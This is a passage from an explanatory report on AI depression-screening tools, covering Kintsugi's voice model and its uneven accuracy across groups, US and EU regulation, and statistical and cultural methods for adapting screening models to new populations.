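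According to the slides, the tool might also return no clear answer for 35% of patients, up from about 20% in the published study. Leaving out hard cases makes the remaining results look better. A fair comparison between groups would therefore need to include the share of patients in each group who got no clear answer, as the supplement to the earlier study did.

To sell the tool for diagnosis in the United States, Kintsugi needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it sought through the "De Novo" route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Hart reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the company had four preliminary meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025 but ran out of money before making its final submission. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), puts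 the cost of the regulatory work at $16 million. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was closing and would release its core work for anyone to use. Her statement that Kintsugi "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" could mislead readers, because the company never got clearance.

The company's slides describe one earlier use in care, at a behavioural-health platform called Dreavita. They report a 19-fold return on investment and quote a satisfied therapist, but give no accuracy figures for any group of patients, so they don't show whether the tool was fair there.

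Kintsugi's released model is newer than the one in the 2025 study, so the figures in the table don't apply to it. According to its documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the company trained and tested it on about 863 hours of speech from roughly 35,000 people, mostly in American English. It is built on the English version of Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model, which casts doubt on the claim that the product works in any language. The developers say the model uses only the sound of speech, not the words, but a system first trained to recognise English words may respond differently to other languages.

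The documentation reports no accuracy by group either. But Kintsugi released the model's scores for its test participants, with their questionnaire results and demographic details. Anyone can use these data to calculate sensitivity for each recorded group, which few makers of screening tools allow. The data hardly cover some languages, so they can't be used to measure how well the model works in those languages.

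Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that companies would probably use the released model as a starting point and add their own data and testing. He warned that errors remained a risk, partly because depression appears differently across languages and cultures.

### What follows a miss or a false alarm

Suppose a clinic gets a clear result from Kintsugi's tool for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. At the overall rates in the 2025 study, the tool would flag 71 of those 100 and 239 of the other 900. Of the 310 flagged patients, 23% would score 10 or more. The published figure of 69% came from a sample in which about 45% of people scored that high.

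Mazur and colleagues argue that the 29 missed patients face little extra risk, because the tool is meant to add to usual care and fewer than 4% of primary-care visits include a depression screen. This is reasonable for a clinic that would otherwise not screen, but wrong for one that drops the questionnaire because the software is quicker, since the questionnaire would have found all 29. A doctor who sees a result of "not detected" might also decide not to ask about mood. The missed patients' average PHQ-9 score was 14.2, just below the range for moderately severe depression, so they were not all borderline cases.

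Missing depression matters most in patients like the woman with headaches and poor sleep, who probably won't bring up her mood herself. If the screening tool doesn't detect her depression, she will get advice only about her headaches.

Her case also shows why some "false alarms" may be correct. If she scored 8 on the PHQ-9, as in one version of the earlier example, a voice tool that flagged her would be right about her illness, but the flag would count as a false alarm under the study's label. The study can't show how often this happened, because that would require clinical interviews with some of the 239.

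Most people the tool wrongly flags will be well and will get an assessment they don't need. Among 900 people without depression, it would wrongly flag about 283 if all were Hispanic and about 203 if all were Asian or Pacific Islander. The tool's higher sensitivity for Hispanic patients therefore comes with more unnecessary follow-up.

The flag might also end up in the patient's medical record, where later clinicians could mistake it for a diagnosis. Kintsugi designed its tool to run in the background of a call, and Chang's slides describe it as "invisible to the patient". Patients who don't know that software has assessed their voice can't challenge the result. People in a community with reason to distrust mental-health services could become less willing to see a doctor if they learned about the assessment afterwards.

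Even when a screening tool correctly flags a patient, a clinician still has to decide whether the patient has depression. At the Rutgers clinics described earlier, clinicians may have overlooked depression in Black patients whose questionnaire scores suggested it. A tool that worked equally well for Black and White patients would not fix that problem, and a trial that examined only the tool's output would not detect it.

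Public release of the model adds another risk. Hart pointed out that employers or insurers could use it to look for signs of depression outside clinics, where someone who is flagged might lose a job rather than get care. Chang replied that these organisations face the highest barriers to using the technology and that underuse is the more realistic danger.

So far, these consequences have mostly been inferred rather than observed. Mazur and colleagues did not follow participants into care, and they call for further studies of what errors lead to in practice. Gupta (2025), an official who oversees such devices, lists similar harms in the presentation *FDA Perspective*: wrong or late diagnosis, unsuitable treatment and a missed crisis. He gives "lack of generalizability" as one cause, which would include a tool failing in a population unlike the one it was trained on.

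### What the FDA asks for

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to its briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The authorised diagnostic products Gupta gives as examples help assess autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, not depression.

The FDA wrote the paper for a meeting with its outside digital health advisers on 6 November. The advisers mainly discussed a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, then versions that would also diagnose it without a clinician. The FDA's summary of the meeting records concern about bias "magnified at scale" and about unequal access because of language and literacy. The advisers also worried that underserved patients might end up with software while others saw a person. They wanted trials that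 exclude as few people as possible and report how often a device misses safety problems. For a device that diagnoses depression by itself, they also wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses.

Kintsugi's published study excluded everyone who didn't answer in English, so it could not have revealed a failure in other languages. Excluding fewer people would make such failures easier to detect. But the committee only gives advice, and its members were discussing generative AI, not voice software like Kintsugi's.

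The FDA's more general recommendations are in a January 2025 draft on AI in medical devices, which the agency labels nonbinding and not for implementation. According to Innolitics's copy of the text, the FDA recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, with race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. The law firm Fenwick, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, notes that the draft also mentions analyzing subgroups separately to check for bias. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the document was still a draft and that finishing it was a top priority for the next 12 months.

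Kintsugi's paper uses the same categories that the draft gives as examples, which are race, ethnicity, sex and age. A developer could follow those examples exactly and still not know whether its tool works for recent immigrants to the United States. A reviewer could also ask for results by language, since the categories are only examples, but a developer can avoid that request by stating that the product is for English-speaking adults. That label would be honest, but it would leave other patients without a tested tool.

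According to the briefing paper, most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA has not reviewed. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, complains that other companies avoid it by calling a product "general wellness", by using an exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions, or by adding a disclaimer.

The exemption became easier to use in January 2026, when the FDA said it would relax enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A program that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis of depression might qualify, in which case the FDA would not check how well it works for different groups.

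The rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August and asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI before and after sale. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Discrimination law, European law and international guidance

Other rules cover clinics as well as developers, or apply in other countries. None of the main ones requires developers to report a tool's accuracy by language or culture.

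| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US health-care non-discrimination rule (2024) | clinics, hospitals and insurers that receive federal money | reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision-support tools |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | manufacturers | clinical evidence for the patients a device is meant for |
| EU AI Act (2024) | mainly developers of high-risk systems | representative data, suited to the setting where the system will work |
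| World Health Organization guidance on large multimodal models (2024) | mainly governments and developers | independent audits after release, with published results for different groups |

The American rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Its definition of national origin includes the cultural and linguistic characteristics of a group. A clinic could therefore break the rule by relying on a tool that works poorly for Spanish speakers, even if it works equally well for English speakers of every race.

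But the duty to look for problems is narrower than the ban on discrimination. A clinic must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use a protected characteristic as an input. A voice model can produce different results by sex or ethnicity without using either as an input, as Kintsugi's figures show. The clinic might have no reason to check such a tool, and the rule doesn't oblige the developer to supply the figures the clinic would need to do so.

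The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of moving a model between countries. Software that helps diagnose depression would normally need an outside body's approval under the medical-device law, and that requirement also makes it "high-risk" under the Act. Its developer must use data that take account of the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting where people will use it, as far as its intended purpose requires. A company selling an American model in Portugal would have to consider whether American recordings were good enough. The instructions must also state how well the software performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", and the Act doesn't specify that language or culture makes this appropriate.

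These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay it by up to a year.

The World Health Organization's nonbinding guidance to governments recommends that independent auditors publish the effects of large models used at scale, broken down by user characteristics such as age, race or disability. The guidance covers models that generate text or other content, so a government could follow it fully without having a voice classifier like Kintsugi's audited.

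## Attempts to make models work across groups

If a screening tool misses far more depressed people in one community than in others, a health service can correct the tool mathematically, retrain it on local data, or change its questions. The easiest corrections need no new diagnoses, but they rely on assumptions that fail when symptoms differ between communities.

### Corrections that need no local diagnoses

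Importance weighting, which the statistician Shimodaira proposed in 2000, makes the training data resemble the population that the model will meet. Each training example gets a weight:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

The source is the population that supplied the training data, and the target is the new one. If an input is twice as common in the target as in the source, each training example with that input gets twice the weight. Developers need only unlabelled data from the target to calculate these weights. *Stratified Learning* (2021) explains that they can train a second model to predict which population an input came from, then calculate the weights from its predictions.

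The method assumes covariate shift, which doesn't hold in the earlier example of populations A and B. In A, 17% of people voice low mood, compared with 8.5% in B, so A's training examples get a weight of 0.5 if the person voiced low mood and 1.10 if not. The 20 depressed people and 810 others in A who didn't voice low mood now count as 22 and 893. Their estimated risk is still 2.4%, but the true risk for people in B who don't voice low mood is 6.6%.

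Whichever populations are chosen, weighting gives people with the same input the same weight, so it can't change the share of them who are depressed. It can only help a simple model fit the kinds of patient who are common in the target population, at the expense of the others.

Very large weights also make a model unreliable, because a few training examples dominate it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's solution of raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10. This makes the model more stable, but it matches the target less closely.

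Label-shift correction begins with the method described earlier, in which Lipton and colleagues estimate the new rate of depression from the model's known error rates. Suppose 20% of people in a new population are depressed and everyone talks about mood as people do in A. The model flags 24% of them, and the method solves:

0.24 = 0.80 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p)

The developer correctly estimates that 20% of the new group is depressed, compared with 10% of the training data. The developer then gives depressed training examples a weight of 2 (0.20/0.10) and the others a weight of 0.89 (0.80/0.90). This raises the estimated risk for people who don't voice low mood from 2.4% to the correct figure of 5.3%.

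However, depression is equally common in A and B, so a developer who knew this would give every example a weight of 1, leaving the model unchanged. Reweighting with an estimated rate could make the model worse. In the version of B where 10% of people without depression voice low mood, the method estimated the rate of depression at 4.3%. Reweighting for that rate lowers the estimated risk for people who don't voice low mood to 1.0%, when their true risk is 6.9%.

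Lipton and colleagues tested their method for correcting a model without labels from the new population on images, including handwritten digits. A "7" looks much the same however common 7s are in the data. They point out that this kind of correction is impossible unless something is known to be the same in both populations. If depression symptoms differ in the new population, correcting the model therefore needs some diagnoses from that population.

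### Group thresholds

A developer who has some local diagnoses from each group can set a separate threshold for each one. This assumes that the model ranks people well within every group and that only the threshold is wrong. Kintsugi's voice tool seems to fit this assumption for men and women, since it separated depressed people from others about equally well in both sexes but flagged women much more readily.

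*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) tested group thresholds and four other corrections on models that predicted depression from factors such as income, medical history and childhood adversity. The data came from 911 young people in an American study of child maltreatment, 4,184 students in Nice, 36,259 participants in an American national survey and 461,033 British adults.

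The study's threshold method finds groups with below-average sensitivity and adjusts each group's threshold until its sensitivity matches the overall figure, while trying to limit false positives. In 32 comparisons, scored on both accuracy and equal sensitivity, it came first 18 times. Reweighing, which weights the training examples so that depression is equally common in every group, came first 12 times. In the American survey, reweighing cut the gap in sensitivity between income groups from 25 percentage points to 9.

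The researchers developed the threshold method that performed best, so an independent test would be useful. They also found that correcting a model for one characteristic, such as sex, often made it less fair on another. Among the 911 young Americans, correcting for sex noticeably reduced accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

The threshold method is meant for gaps that arise because depression is more common in one group. A model trained on data in which fewer men are depressed gives men lower scores, and a lower threshold compensates. But if the depressed people in a group don't show the signs the model uses, a lower threshold mostly adds false alarms. In B, raising sensitivity to 80% with low mood as the only input added about 14 false alarms for each extra case detected.

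### Recalibrating and refitting

Recalibration keeps a model's weights and changes only the constant b, so that the average prediction matches the local rate of depression. Refitting also estimates new weights from local data. Brathwaite, Rocha and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the risk of future depression among school-attending adolescents in Nigeria*, tried both with a model from Pelotas, Brazil. The model predicts which teenagers will be depressed about three years later, rather than screening for current depression. They applied it to 1,928 students in Lagos, 11.8% of whom were depressed at follow-up.

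| | AUC | Error in average risk (ideal 0) | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, adjusted for overfitting | 0.71 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Lagos, original model | 0.62 | 1.96 | 0.64 |
| Lagos, recalibrated | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Lagos, refitted | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

The original model underestimated the odds of depression in Lagos by a factor of about seven (an error of 1.96 on the log-odds scale). Recalibration fixed this but couldn't improve the AUC, because raising everyone's odds by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. It also left the slope at 0.64, which means the model's high and low predictions were still too far apart.

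Refitting raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.66, which is less than half of what had been lost, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. Wrong weights were therefore probably only part of the problem. The Lagos survey lacked four of the model's 11 inputs, including the student's relationship with each parent, and the other seven may predict depression less well in Lagos than in Pelotas.

The model did no better in some countries that might seem closer to its training conditions. *Assessing a prediction model for depression risk using an early adolescent sample* (Xu, MacSweeney and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.59 in Britain and 0.63 in New Zealand. The highest AUC outside Brazil was 0.73 in Nepal, though only 126 people took part there. The model's accuracy doesn't seem to fall in proportion to cultural distance.

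When Xu and colleagues tested the score on American children aged 9 to 11, refitting it raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.76. Only 58 of the 7,709 children became depressed, so the new weights are based on few cases. The researchers suggest that the score may be better suited to research projects with enough data to refit it than to ordinary clinics.

Collecting enough local cases is a serious obstacle. To measure sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, a clinic needs around 100 depressed patients. If 10% of its patients are depressed, it has to give diagnostic interviews to about 1,000 people. Refitting a model with many inputs requires more patients still. Even then, local data may not help. Training on Black Facebook users' own posts did not improve predictions for them.

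### Pooled training and aligned representations

A developer who can't collect enough data in one place can pool labelled data from several. This works if some signs of depression are the same everywhere, or if the model can identify the population from its other inputs. Tao and colleagues cite a study that predicted depression severity from German, Hungarian and Italian speech. The model's typical error in tests on another language was 8.3 to 9.8 points, but 5.1 when the researchers trained it on German and Hungarian and tested it on Italian. Pooling may have helped, or the Italian speakers' scores may have varied less, which makes any prediction look more accurate.

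Another option is to train a model on a large foreign dataset, then adapt it with a small local one. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) used English and Mandarin recordings labelled for emotion to measure how much local speech this takes. For arousal (how energetic the speaker sounds), adapting on only two hours of speech helped. For valence (how positive or negative the emotion is), the adapted model needed 10 to 20 hours to match one trained from scratch on 100 hours.

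Detecting depression would probably require more recordings than this suggests. A person's emotion can change from one clip to the next, so each clip can have its own label, but depression lasts for weeks, so 20 hours of speech from 50 people provides only 50 labels.

A third option is to align the embeddings of different languages, as Pattanayak and colleagues did with CLeaD. Research on Parkinson's disease suggests that alignment mainly substitutes for training data from patients who speak the target language. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports a severe imbalance between sensitivity and specificity when the training data included no such patients, which is also when alignment helped most. Adding them largely removed the imbalance, and most differences between methods were then within the margin of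 error.

Alignment can also remove real information. If depression is twice as common in one population as in another, people in the first should sound more depressed on average, and a method that makes the averages equal will hide some of that difference. Alignment cannot recover information missing from the input, such as low mood that a patient never mentions.

Large language models are, in effect, already trained on pooled text from many languages. In their survey of psychological computing, Chen and colleagues argue that multilingual training captures differences in language but not differences in what a measure means across cultures. Experiments by Sakai and colleagues fit this view, since prompting models in local languages didn't reliably bring their symptom choices closer to the expected pattern.

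### A small model on standardised clinical data

Some models work well at new sites. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, trained a model on 366 inpatients in Münster, Germany, and tested it on nine other samples. They started with 76 variables and kept the five most useful: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), emotional abuse in childhood, and the severity of bodily symptoms.

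The sites had used three different depression questionnaires, so the researchers converted each score to a percentage of the maximum. A PHQ-9 score of 9 out of 27, for example, becomes 33%. Predicted and actual severity correlated at 0.60 across the new samples, ranging from 0.48 in the general population to 0.73 among other inpatients at the same hospital. The general-population sample had only two of the five inputs, so the researchers filled in the other three with typical values from Münster.

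This shows that a model can work across research volunteers, hospital wards and outpatient clinics, at least when it uses a few inputs that each site measures in a similar way. But the nine samples were culturally similar, with eight from Germany and one that combined several European sites. Richter and colleagues checked whether the model's errors varied with age or sex, but they don't report checking for differences by ethnicity, language or migration.

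The study also provides little evidence about screening, because every participant had, or reported having had, a diagnosis of depression. The model estimated how severe their symptoms were. Patients whose depression no doctor had recognised, like most of the depressed patients in the Ethiopian clinics, could not have been in the data.

### Asking about bodily complaints

If depressed people in B don't mention low mood, the tool can look for something they do mention. Suppose 80% of depressed people in B report bodily complaints, as do 30% of everyone else. The tool now flags anyone who mentions low mood or a bodily complaint, including the woman with headaches and poor sleep.

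Flagging bodily complaints as well as low mood raises the number of depressed people the tool finds from 40 to 88 out of 100, because 48 of the 60 who don't voice low mood report a bodily complaint. It also raises false alarms from 45 to about 302, because about 257 of the 855 people without depression who don't voice low mood report a bodily complaint too.

| Rule in B | Depressed people found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Positive predictive value |
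|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Bodily complaint | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Either | 88 | 302 | 23% |
| Both | 32 | 14 | 70% |

These figures assume that the two complaints are independent, both among depressed people and among everyone else. The "either" rule finds only 80 of the 100 depressed people if all those who voice low mood also have a bodily complaint, but it finds all 100 if the two complaints overlap as little as possible.

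Each extra case found comes with about five false alarms, far fewer than the 14 from flagging people at random. A small clinic couldn't give all 390 flagged people a full assessment, but it could give them the PHQ-9. At the pooled estimates of 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the questionnaire would flag 75 of the 88 depressed people and 45 of the 302 who aren't depressed. The clinic would have as many false alarms as under the original rule but find nearly twice as many depressed people. In practice it would probably find somewhat fewer than 75, because people who don't mention low mood to a doctor may not report it on the form either.

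In *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, Haroz, Bass and colleagues (2017) applied the idea of wider questions in a 29-item questionnaire that includes common complaints from the qualitative studies described earlier, such as headaches and social isolation. They tested it on 147 clinic patients in Yangon, Myanmar, and compared the results with psychiatrists' diagnoses.

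The new questionnaire had an AUC of 0.75 for depressive disorders, compared with 0.74 for the PHQ-9, so its 20 extra questions made almost no difference. This comparison favoured the PHQ-9, because the psychiatrists used the *DSM* criteria that the PHQ-9 is based on. The new questionnaire also explained 7% of the variation in patients' difficulty with everyday tasks beyond what age, suicidal thoughts and the PHQ-9 explained. It may therefore pick up distress that matters to patients but falls outside the diagnosis.

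The items about bodily symptoms caused some problems. In follow-up interviews, most people attributed stomach pain to illness or spicy food, and a quarter found "feeling weakness in your heart" hard to understand. Many of the patients did have a medical illness, and bodily complaints are a weaker sign of depression in a clinic where most people come for physical illness.

### Questions in local terms

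Developers can also write screening questions using symptoms and words that patients recognise. For *Detection of depression in low resource settings*, researchers in Nepal used focus groups to adapt the PHQ-9. They replaced "feeling down, depressed" with words for frustration and despair, and added a phrase about losing one's family's social standing to the item on failure. They also asked patients about two local categories of distress: heart-mind problems, which involve emotions and memories and carry little stigma, and brain-mind problems, which involve thinking and behaviour and which people associate with madness.

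The researchers tested these questions on 125 primary-care patients, 17 of whom had depression according to a structured interview.

| Question | Depressed people identified (of 17) | Others wrongly flagged (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked PHQ-9, 10 or more | 16 | about 22 |
| Heart-mind problems | 16 | 79 |
| Brain-mind problems | 8 | 4 |

A single question about heart-mind problems identified as many depressed people as the full PHQ-9, but it also flagged nearly three-quarters of people without depression, so it is better suited to deciding who should fill in the questionnaire. According to *Culture and mental health in Nepal*, asking first about heart-mind problems and daily functioning could make screening more efficient and more accurate. The study didn't compare the reworked PHQ-9 with a literal translation, so it is unclear how much the new wording helped.

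Screening with idioms of distress alone is usually less accurate than this. The Nepali paper cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which such screening correctly identified 61% of people with depression and 78% of those without it. But idioms can make a questionnaire easier to answer. *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms* reports that people with HIV in Rakai, Uganda, found a questionnaire about "thinking too much" relatively easy. On the PHQ-9's concentration item, they focused on the examples (reading a newspaper or watching television) and mostly ignored the question about concentration.

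### Language models tuned on Nigerian Pidgin

Researchers can also train models on local wording. In the pilot study *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (January 2026), Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues wanted models to understand phrases such as "my head dey heavy", which can mean low energy or difficulty thinking. They collected 432 spoken answers from Nigerians aged 18 to 40. The prompts, each matched to a PHQ-9 item, included questions about eating patterns and about a time when the person slept well.

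After transcription, a team of psychologists, computational linguists and native speakers gave each answer a severity score from 0 to 3 and explained its slang and idioms. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 345 answers. They set aside 42 answers for the final test.

| Model | Correct severity score | F1 | Self-harm content handled correctly |
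|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 71.8% | 0.61 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 82.7% | 0.75 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 0.89 | 100% |

None of the three accuracy figures is possible with 42 answers, since 39 correct would be 92.9% and 40 would be 95.2%. All three would fit a test of 110 answers, so the paper may describe the test incorrectly. If GPT-4.1 did get 40 of 42 right, its true accuracy could be from about 84% to 99%.

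The researchers credit fine-tuning on local data for the good results, but they didn't test the models without it. GPT-4.1 might already have understood most of the Pidgin. The researchers also don't report how many speakers there were or whether the same person's answers could be in both the training and test data. If everyone answered nine prompts, there were only 48 speakers.

The labels also limit the conclusions. A PHQ-9 score depends on how often a symptom occurred in the past two weeks, which an answer about "a time you had restful sleep" may not mention. The models learned to predict annotators' scores for single answers. The study did not add up each person's scores or compare them with a diagnosis, so it has no sensitivity or specificity for depression.

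The pilot shows that a Nigerian team could collect and label this kind of data, and that at least one model could reproduce the team's judgements fairly well. The next step would be to give new speakers clinical interviews and compare the diagnoses with scores from a tuned model, an untuned one and a Pidgin PHQ-9. Phi-3-mini mishandled nearly a fifth of the self-harm content even after fine-tuning, which matters for anyone planning to run a small model on a clinic's own computers.

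### Whether to use a person's group as an input

Better questions reduce the need to include a person's population in a model but don't eliminate it. Suppose bodily complaints are equally common in A and B, both among depressed people and among others. Someone who reports a bodily complaint but not low mood then has a 16% chance of depression in B and a 6% chance in A. A model trained on both populations without population labels would estimate the risk at 11% for all such people. Flagging them produces about 5 false alarms per extra case found in B and 15 in A, so a model given each person's population could flag them only in B.

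Including a person's group in the model can lead to stereotyping. In practice, the input would be a box ticked on a form, such as "Asian", and the model would apply the group's average to people who don't fit it. Defenders can correctly point out that every statistical model bases its predictions on people with similar inputs, but this doesn't show that the group label is worth including. Developers can test that by fitting the model with and without the label, giving it the person's own symptoms both times, and comparing the errors in each group.

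People of the same nationality can disagree widely about whether to ask about suicide. In the Nepal focus groups, high-caste men said the suicide item was inappropriate because only mad people think about suicide. Women, and men from lower-caste and ethnic minority groups, said it was important to ask. A model built on the assumption that all Nepalis talk about suicide in the same way would be wrong about many of these people.

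Categories also change meaning when a model is applied to a new population. The Pelotas model uses skin colour, recorded as white or non-white. To apply it to American children, Xu and colleagues had to convert ethnic categories, and children whose parents had described them as "Western European" ended up in the non-white group. A weight that reflects the experience of non-white teenagers in Brazil has no clear meaning for these children. Xu and colleagues call such binary categories reductive.

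Migrants and people of mixed background may fit no category well. The Punjabi questionnaire did no better than chance among long-settled Punjabis in London, which shows that a person's origin can stop being a useful guide. In Dang and colleagues' American survey data, the models had the lowest sensitivity for people recorded as multiracial or "other". In the British data, sensitivity was lowest for people who didn't know or preferred not to state their ethnicity. Most of the ethnic differences weren't statistically significant, but a tool with a separate threshold for each group would still need a rule for people who don't answer. Giving them the most sensitive threshold in use would at least avoid penalising them for keeping their ethnicity private.

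They may have good reasons for this, since a record that combines ethnicity with a possible mental illness could cause harm if it reached an employer or insurer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of both kinds of information, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In the United States, a tool that used ethnicity as an input could still be legal, but clinics would have a duty to check it for discrimination, as described earlier.

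However, leaving the group out doesn't make a model fair. Dang and colleagues found that this only partly closed the gaps and never ranked first in their 32 comparisons. Inputs such as income or medical history can carry much of the same information. Researchers also need to know people's groups to measure the gaps. A health service can collect this information from volunteers when it tests a tool, without giving it to the model that screens patients.

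Developers can also recalibrate a model by clinic instead of by ethnicity. Everyone at a clinic in Lagos would then get predictions suited to that clinic, whatever their background. This avoids asking patients about their identity, but it won't help a minority whose symptoms differ from those of most patients there.

For most services, it is better to start by asking everyone about a wider range of symptoms, and to add a group label only if it still clearly improves detection. With the figures above, flagging bodily complaints in A finds 16 more depressed people but adds 243 false alarms. If the clinic then gives those 259 people the PHQ-9, at 85% sensitivity and specificity, about 14 of the extra cases and 36 of the false alarms remain.
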